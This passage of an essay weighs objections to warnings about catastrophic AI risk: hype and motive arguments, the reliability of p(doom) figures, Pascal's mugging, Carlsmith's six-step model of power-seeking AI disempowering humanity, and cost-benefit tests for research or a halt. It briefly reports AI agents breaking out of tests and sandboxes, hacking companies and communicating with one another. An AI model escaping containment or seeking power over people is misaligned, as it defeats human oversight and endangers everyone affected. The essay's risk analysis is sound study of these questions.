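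Hinton replies that AI agents breaking out, hacking other companies and communicating with one another seemed like pure fantasy a few years ago, and that all of this has now happened. His examples refute the idea that nothing in science fiction comes true, but they don't show that the later events in these scenarios will happen too.

### Selling the danger

Another objection is that AI companies warn about their products to make them sound powerful, or to get regulations that only big companies can afford to follow.

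One way to test whether the warnings are hype is to look at when they began. Bostrom and MIRI were giving them years before there were any chatbots to sell. Another is to see whether people without shares in AI companies are less worried. Thousands of academics in AI Impacts' surveys gave a median of 5%. If the warnings were hype, insiders would also be calmer in private than in public, but Coxon says they are less calm in private. VandeHei and Allen, who had spoken with dozens of insiders over several months, also found them increasingly "spooked", though reporters' impressions are hard to check. The best evidence of hype would be internal documents in which executives dismissed the danger while publicly warning of it.

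Investors' behaviour doesn't clearly show whether warnings of disaster help or hurt AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a value above $2 trillion, and Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, remarks that investors had been warned. They may have taken the warnings as proof of a powerful product, or they may have ignored them. LeCun calls talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", while some of his fellow sceptics call it clever marketing. If he is right, they are wrong, though the companies may still have intended it as marketing and badly misjudged their customers.

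Suppose the hype theory is right about a particular chief executive. How much should that change a listener's mind? Imagine that Nadia gives the danger a 10% chance of being serious. Then she hears the executive warn about it. She thinks he would be 90% likely to say this if the danger were serious and 60% likely to say it anyway, for publicity. Her estimate should rise to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 14%.

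If she decides he would be just as likely to say it whether or not it were true, her estimate should stay at 10%. His greed gives her no reason to go below 10% in either case. A speaker's motive can make testimony worthless, but it rarely makes that testimony evidence for the opposite.

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had less to gain from the company's success than colleagues who stayed. This is evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong.

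Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere but explains why many people doubt it. If he believed in a 10–50% chance of extinction next year, he writes, he would be out of his mind with fear, yet Hubinger announced his estimate in the tone of somebody sharing a fun fact about the office. The tone is odd, but people who expect disaster often go on working, and a person who thinks somebody will build superintelligence anyway may sensibly want to be involved. Some staff at the AISI and three leading AI companies had sought counselling or taken time off because of such fears, according to a Financial Times report cited by Forlini.

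### The politics of inevitability

The complaint about motives also has a political version. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published by Noema in December 2025, the digital humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan argues that today's "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep us safe from it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* reports his view that predictions of superintelligence are closer to politics than to scientific consensus. He says that when people accept that AGI is coming whatever they do, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

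He is right that there is no consensus, as the surveys show, and he is right to notice who benefits from the word "inevitable". A company that says a dangerous machine is certain to arrive has a ready excuse for building it first. If people who give warnings usually ended by asking for more power, money or trust for themselves, that would be evidence for his account.

Experts disagree about whether to take superintelligence scenarios seriously. Irving wants a pause, and MIRI says nobody should build superintelligence at all. Both reject the idea that it is inevitable as firmly as O'Sullivan does, and someone who shares their fears has even more reason than he has to want the public to decide. His essay is therefore a better argument against leaving superintelligence to a few companies than against the claim that it would be dangerous.

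### A shared ideology

LeCun blames effective altruism, the movement described in the survey section, for much of the alarm. He calls it "super toxic", thinks its followers in AI companies suffer from "paranoia", and points to family and professional ties between Anthropic's founders and the movement's funders. In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader charge against seven movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, whose beliefs they group under the acronym TESCREAL.

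People outside these circles worry too, which weakens the charge. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who had barely thought about the subject were about as worried as the rest. Hinton spent decades on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Some people also join the movement after becoming worried about AI, so it is hard to tell whether the movement caused their worry.

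Shared beliefs matter when counting how many experts independently hold a view. If three colleagues at Anthropic have spent years discussing the same essays, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three. The same applies to a long list of signatures. Someone who discounts the list for this reason still has to consider the signers' argument, just as she would if a single stranger had sent it.

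### Attention for present harms

Gebru and Human Rights Watch argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as spreading false information or treating some groups unfairly. The 2009 panel made a milder version of this argument when it asked for a "re-focusing of attention on actionable, shorter-term challenges".

Researchers can test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in a 2025 PNAS paper, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read about existential threats became more concerned about them, but no less concerned about immediate harms. That is fairly strong evidence about the public, but it doesn't settle whether the same holds for organizations that can't cover everything, such as a regulator with twelve staff or a newspaper with one technology reporter. To show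 distraction there, a critic would need evidence that funding, legislation or news coverage devoted to immediate harms declined as talk of extinction grew.

Even if arguing about superintelligence were proven to distract from more urgent problems, that would not change the probability of catastrophe. Some of the work on urgent problems also applies to superintelligence. A properly built sandbox would have protected Hugging Face in July, and better sandboxes would be useful against a more capable system too.

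### The sceptics' own interests

*Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), by the risk researcher Seth Baum, argued that technology companies could spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, much as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had paid to spread doubt about inconvenient science. He thought most of the existing doubt was honest, but that more would be easy to spread because the subject is uncertain and there were already plenty of sceptics to quote.

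Baum expected big corporations to play the danger down, but he was only partly right, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise it. His prediction better fits Nvidia, their supplier. Nvidia makes most of its money from AI data centres, so it would lose a great deal if governments slowed AI development, and its chief executive, Huang, is the most outspoken of the optimists. He accuses those who warn of the end of the world of hidden motives, though he admits he doesn't know what they are (Hong 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). By that standard, his own financial interest is a reason to discount his optimism too.

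The other prominent sceptics have interests too. LeCun, who founded a rival company, has predicted a "big bubble explosion" for AI labs unless they raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Michael helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, which broke down over the company's demands for safeguards on military use. The two sides were in court when he dismissed Coxon's warning. Even the 2009 panelists had their field's reputation to protect. None of this shows that the sceptics were wrong, just as Anthropic's share price doesn't show that Hubinger is wrong.

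Huang makes one argument that isn't about motives. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes him as saying that Hinton's 10% is "not grounded on science" and that the doomsayers' record is "horrible". Hinton agrees that the figure isn't grounded on science. Huang is at best half right about the record. People have predicted many apocalypses that never came, but in the 2022 tournament the more worried experts underestimated AI's progress by less than the calmer superforecasters did. Two days before Scribner's article appeared, Fortune reported Huang's own forecast for 2030, a "0% chance" of the end of the world, for which he offered no research either.

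## How unlikely must a catastrophe be before it can be ignored?

If Huang's 0% were right, nobody would need to prepare for an AI catastrophe. With any higher estimate, people have to decide whether preparing is worth the money, effort or sacrifices it requires. That depends on how bad the catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is. Hardly anyone would board a plane that had a 2% chance of crashing, even though most people wouldn't carry an umbrella for the same chance of rain.

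### Eight in 10,000 a year

LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is 24 years away. If the chance is the same every year, it must be about 8 in 10,000 a year to leave a 98% chance of getting through all 24 years ((1 − 0.00084)²⁴ ≈ 0.98).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a guideline that the risk of severe damage to a reactor's core should be no more than 1 in 10,000 per year. NRC (1997) traces this figure to a 1987 letter from the commission's advisory committee. The figure has never been a full safety goal, and in 2000 the NRC declined to make preventing core damage one. A reactor with the annual risk that LEAP's expert sees in AI would have eight times the risk the guideline allows.

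But a reactor's core can be damaged without causing a catastrophe. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and nobody died in the accident. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, considered a plant that had a large, early release of radioactive material once in 100,000 years. Even with the most serious releases anyone might expect, a neighbour's risk of early death was less than 1/20,000 of the NRC's limit. In 1976, the advisory committee suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor per year for accidents about as deadly as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). That limit is a closer comparison for the AI figure, which is more than 800 times as high, for an event that would kill millions of times as many people.

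The guideline also applies to each reactor separately, and the United States has more than 90. If every reactor barely met it, the country could expect a damaged core about once a century, far more often than the AI figure implies for a catastrophe.

The numbers are also produced differently. Engineers calculate the chance of core damage partly from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which break often enough for their failures to be counted. LEAP's 2% is the middle of a range of opinions. But American regulators had no method for calculating reactor risk until 1975, according to the NRC history. Before then they imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of protection. When the advisory committee called for numerical goals in 1979, it accepted that engineering judgement would sometimes be the only basis for a decision.

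An annual average also doesn't show when the risk is greatest. The AI models that make forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 0.01% chance, or 1 in 10,000, of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months, which happens to match the reactor guideline. Their forecast of 6% by 2050 averages about 25 in 10,000 a year, so most of the risk they forecast comes later.

### "A hunch with a percent sign"

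Some critics think nobody should do this arithmetic, because the numbers that go into it are meaningless. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to show that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check Graunt's figure, but there are no comparable records for checking an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

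Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the same complaint about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which she misreports as a forecast for 2030. She calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that the median of many hunches is just another hunch. She adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong.

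In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that even an accurate number would be much use. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. A perfect forecast could still have left them unprepared for laptops and game consoles.

These critics are right that p(doom) is not a frequency, and that a single percentage doesn't tell a government what to do. But 0% has no more data behind it than 10% does, and a government that ignores the danger is acting as if the chance were very low. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) makes this point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writing that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no forecast. He gives numbers because a phrase such as "significant risk" is even harder to debate.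 One reader may take it to mean 1% and another 40%, without discovering that they disagree.

The failed prophecies are weaker evidence than they seem, because a correct prophecy of human extinction would leave nobody to record it. They do show that people are quick to believe the world is ending, which is a good reason to ask for arguments instead of trusting someone's sense of dread. Harford says we need serious conversations about how to stop AI killing everyone, and doubts only that swapping estimates is a good way to begin them.

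### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that multiplying probabilities by stakes can justify anything. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises his offer to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but he multiplies the reward by its tiny probability and hands over the wallet. However small a probability Pascal chose, the mugger could name a reward large enough to outweigh it.

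If human extinction is bad enough, the same reasoning seems to require people to spend everything they have on preventing it, however silly the story about how it might happen.

The reply is that 2% is not a tiny probability. It is about the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a full pack, and the median in AI Impacts' surveys is higher, at 5%. The stakes don't have to be astronomical either, since a 2% chance of 800 million deaths means 16 million expected deaths, without counting future generations or galaxies. The mugger also has no evidence for his powers, whereas the case for worrying about AI includes real systems that have broken out of their tests.

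The objection is much stronger against someone who concedes that the chance is one in a trillion but still wants drastic action because trillions of people might live in the future. The objection would also matter if the survey answers were far too high. Karger's experiment, described in the survey section, lowered people's estimates of extinction risk almost a million-fold by changing the question's format. If LEAP's 2% were too high by a factor of a million, the true figure would be one in 50 million, and the average number of deaths would be 16. That danger would justify little more than a small research grant.

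One way to answer the mugger is to treat every probability below some cutoff as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But whether a risk falls below the cutoff depends on the period over which it is measured. A 2% chance over 24 years is about one in 430,000 each day, so someone who ignored everything below one in 100,000 would ignore the danger every day until 2050. The same reasoning would lead drivers never to wear seat belts, because a short drive has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, even though the average American has about a 1% lifetime chance of dying on the road. A sensible cutoff would have to apply to the whole period that a decision affects, and 2% would be well above it.

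### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith shows where such a number can come from. His argument concerns AI systems that are better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. He divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the chance of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. In 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated the same steps, as he reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

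| Step | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
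| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that companies would be able and tempted to build dangerous systems. But they gave a far lower overall probability of catastrophe because they expected people to contain the damage. Part of the gap is philosophical, since they gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe.

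Carlsmith calls his 5% "highly-unstable". When he put his lowest and highest plausible values into the calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%. His reviewers' estimates varied even more. Thorstad gave the third step 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, for an overall probability of about one in five million. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the chance was at least 5% but thought that number "much too low".

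The events of 2026 mostly affect the first two steps, since companies now sell agents that plan and that hack better than most experts. If both steps were certain and the rest of Carlsmith's numbers stayed the same, his overall estimate would rise to about 10%. AI progress alone can't raise it further, because the remaining steps depend on how the systems behave and how people respond.

### How multiplication misleads

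In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The Alignment Forum's page on the *multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to show that almost anything looks unlikely once someone divides it into enough stages.

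In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), Yudkowsky says the main error is estimating each stage's probability without properly imagining that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Judged separately, every step has a 50% chance, so multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. It is higher because if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the other steps are likely too.

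The superforecasters may have made this mistake. When they estimated the whole chain directly, they gave it 1%, five times the product of their answers for the individual steps. Multiplying medians can also cause a mismatch. Any chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, so Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind.

Multiplying can also make a disaster look too likely. If a forecaster rates each of six steps at 90% when 80% would be right, she gets 53% for the disaster instead of 26%. Leaving out a necessary step has the same effect, and Carlsmith warns that readers of an argument with very few premises can overlook how many things have to go wrong. He tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but this was a weak check because he was so used to the longer version.

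In *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, the blogger TFD describes a related mistake people make when they list many separate routes to disaster. Suppose someone names ten independent routes and gives each a 2% chance because 2% feels small. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18%. If each route really has a 0.1% chance, the total should be about 1%.

### Moonshine

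People who warn about AI often cite experts who dismissed a technology just before it arrived. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split more atoms. A reactor was running in Chicago nine years later.

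Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, because firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. He was wrong to judge every possible method by them. Szilard needed luck as well, since he didn't know of an element that would sustain his chain reaction until other scientists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms split. Even in 1940, Scientific American ran an article on atomic explosions titled "Don't Worry – It Can't Happen". The blog post *Don’t Worry* connects that article with what Arthur C. Clarke called a "failure of nerve", in which people refuse to follow an argument to its implications and instead declare the result impossible.

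The same project supplies an example for the other side. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to start a runaway reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was practically impossible, and the atmosphere didn't ignite when the Manhattan Project tested a bomb in 1945. Bethe could settle the question because he understood the physics, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

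Neither story shows how often experts are wrong when they dismiss something. Experts' confident dismissals would be worthless if ten of 20 dismissed technologies arrived, but very reliable if ten of 1,000 did. Rutherford could be one of the ten in either case. People also remember mistaken dismissals better than correct ones, such as an expert's rejection of a perpetual motion machine. The scored forecasts in the panels section are better evidence because somebody wrote down all the questions beforehand, and those forecasters erred in both directions.

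### Paying for research and paying for a halt

The NRC's advisory committee proposed in 1980 that even reactors that met its limits should become safer if the improvement was cheap enough, and it suggested spending up to $5 million for each early death prevented. A similar rule works for AI. A measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the chance of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is the loss and C is the cost. At $5 million each, 800 million deaths come to a loss of $4,000 trillion. The other numbers here are invented.

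Suppose a research and monitoring programme costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk. It is worthwhile if p is above one in 4,000. LEAP's 2% is 80 times that, so the programme would still be worthwhile even if the panel's estimate were much too high.

Now suppose that halting the development of advanced AI would cost the world $50 trillion in lost income and delayed medicines, and would remove half the risk. The halt would be worthwhile only if p were above 2.5%. LEAP's 2% is just below that threshold and AI Impacts' 5% is above it, but neither figure is accurate enough to settle the matter. If other countries ignored the halt, so that it removed only a tenth of the risk, p would have to be above 12.5%. If careful companies stopped while reckless ones carried on, the halt might increase the risk, and then no value of p would justify it.

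An estimate like Irving's, about 50%, would meet these thresholds even if other countries don't cooperate. Someone could accept LEAP's 2% and still oppose a halt because they doubt it would work or think it would cost too much. The costs also change over time. When the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing rules in July 2026, its chairman complained that the old ones had "not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs".

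Another advantage of monitoring is that its results can change p. A government unsure about a halt can pay for tests now and decide later, if warning signs come early enough and somebody acts on them. Carlsmith expects a good number of these signs before any trillion-dollar failure, but MIRI doesn't think anyone should count on them.

Research can also be restricted without being halted completely. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined genes from different species, because they feared creating a new disease. They resumed under safety rules after the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, and regulators relaxed the rules over the following years as the experiments went on without causing an epidemic. The pause held back little research because it was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment, so even a fairly small chance of disaster was enough to justify it.
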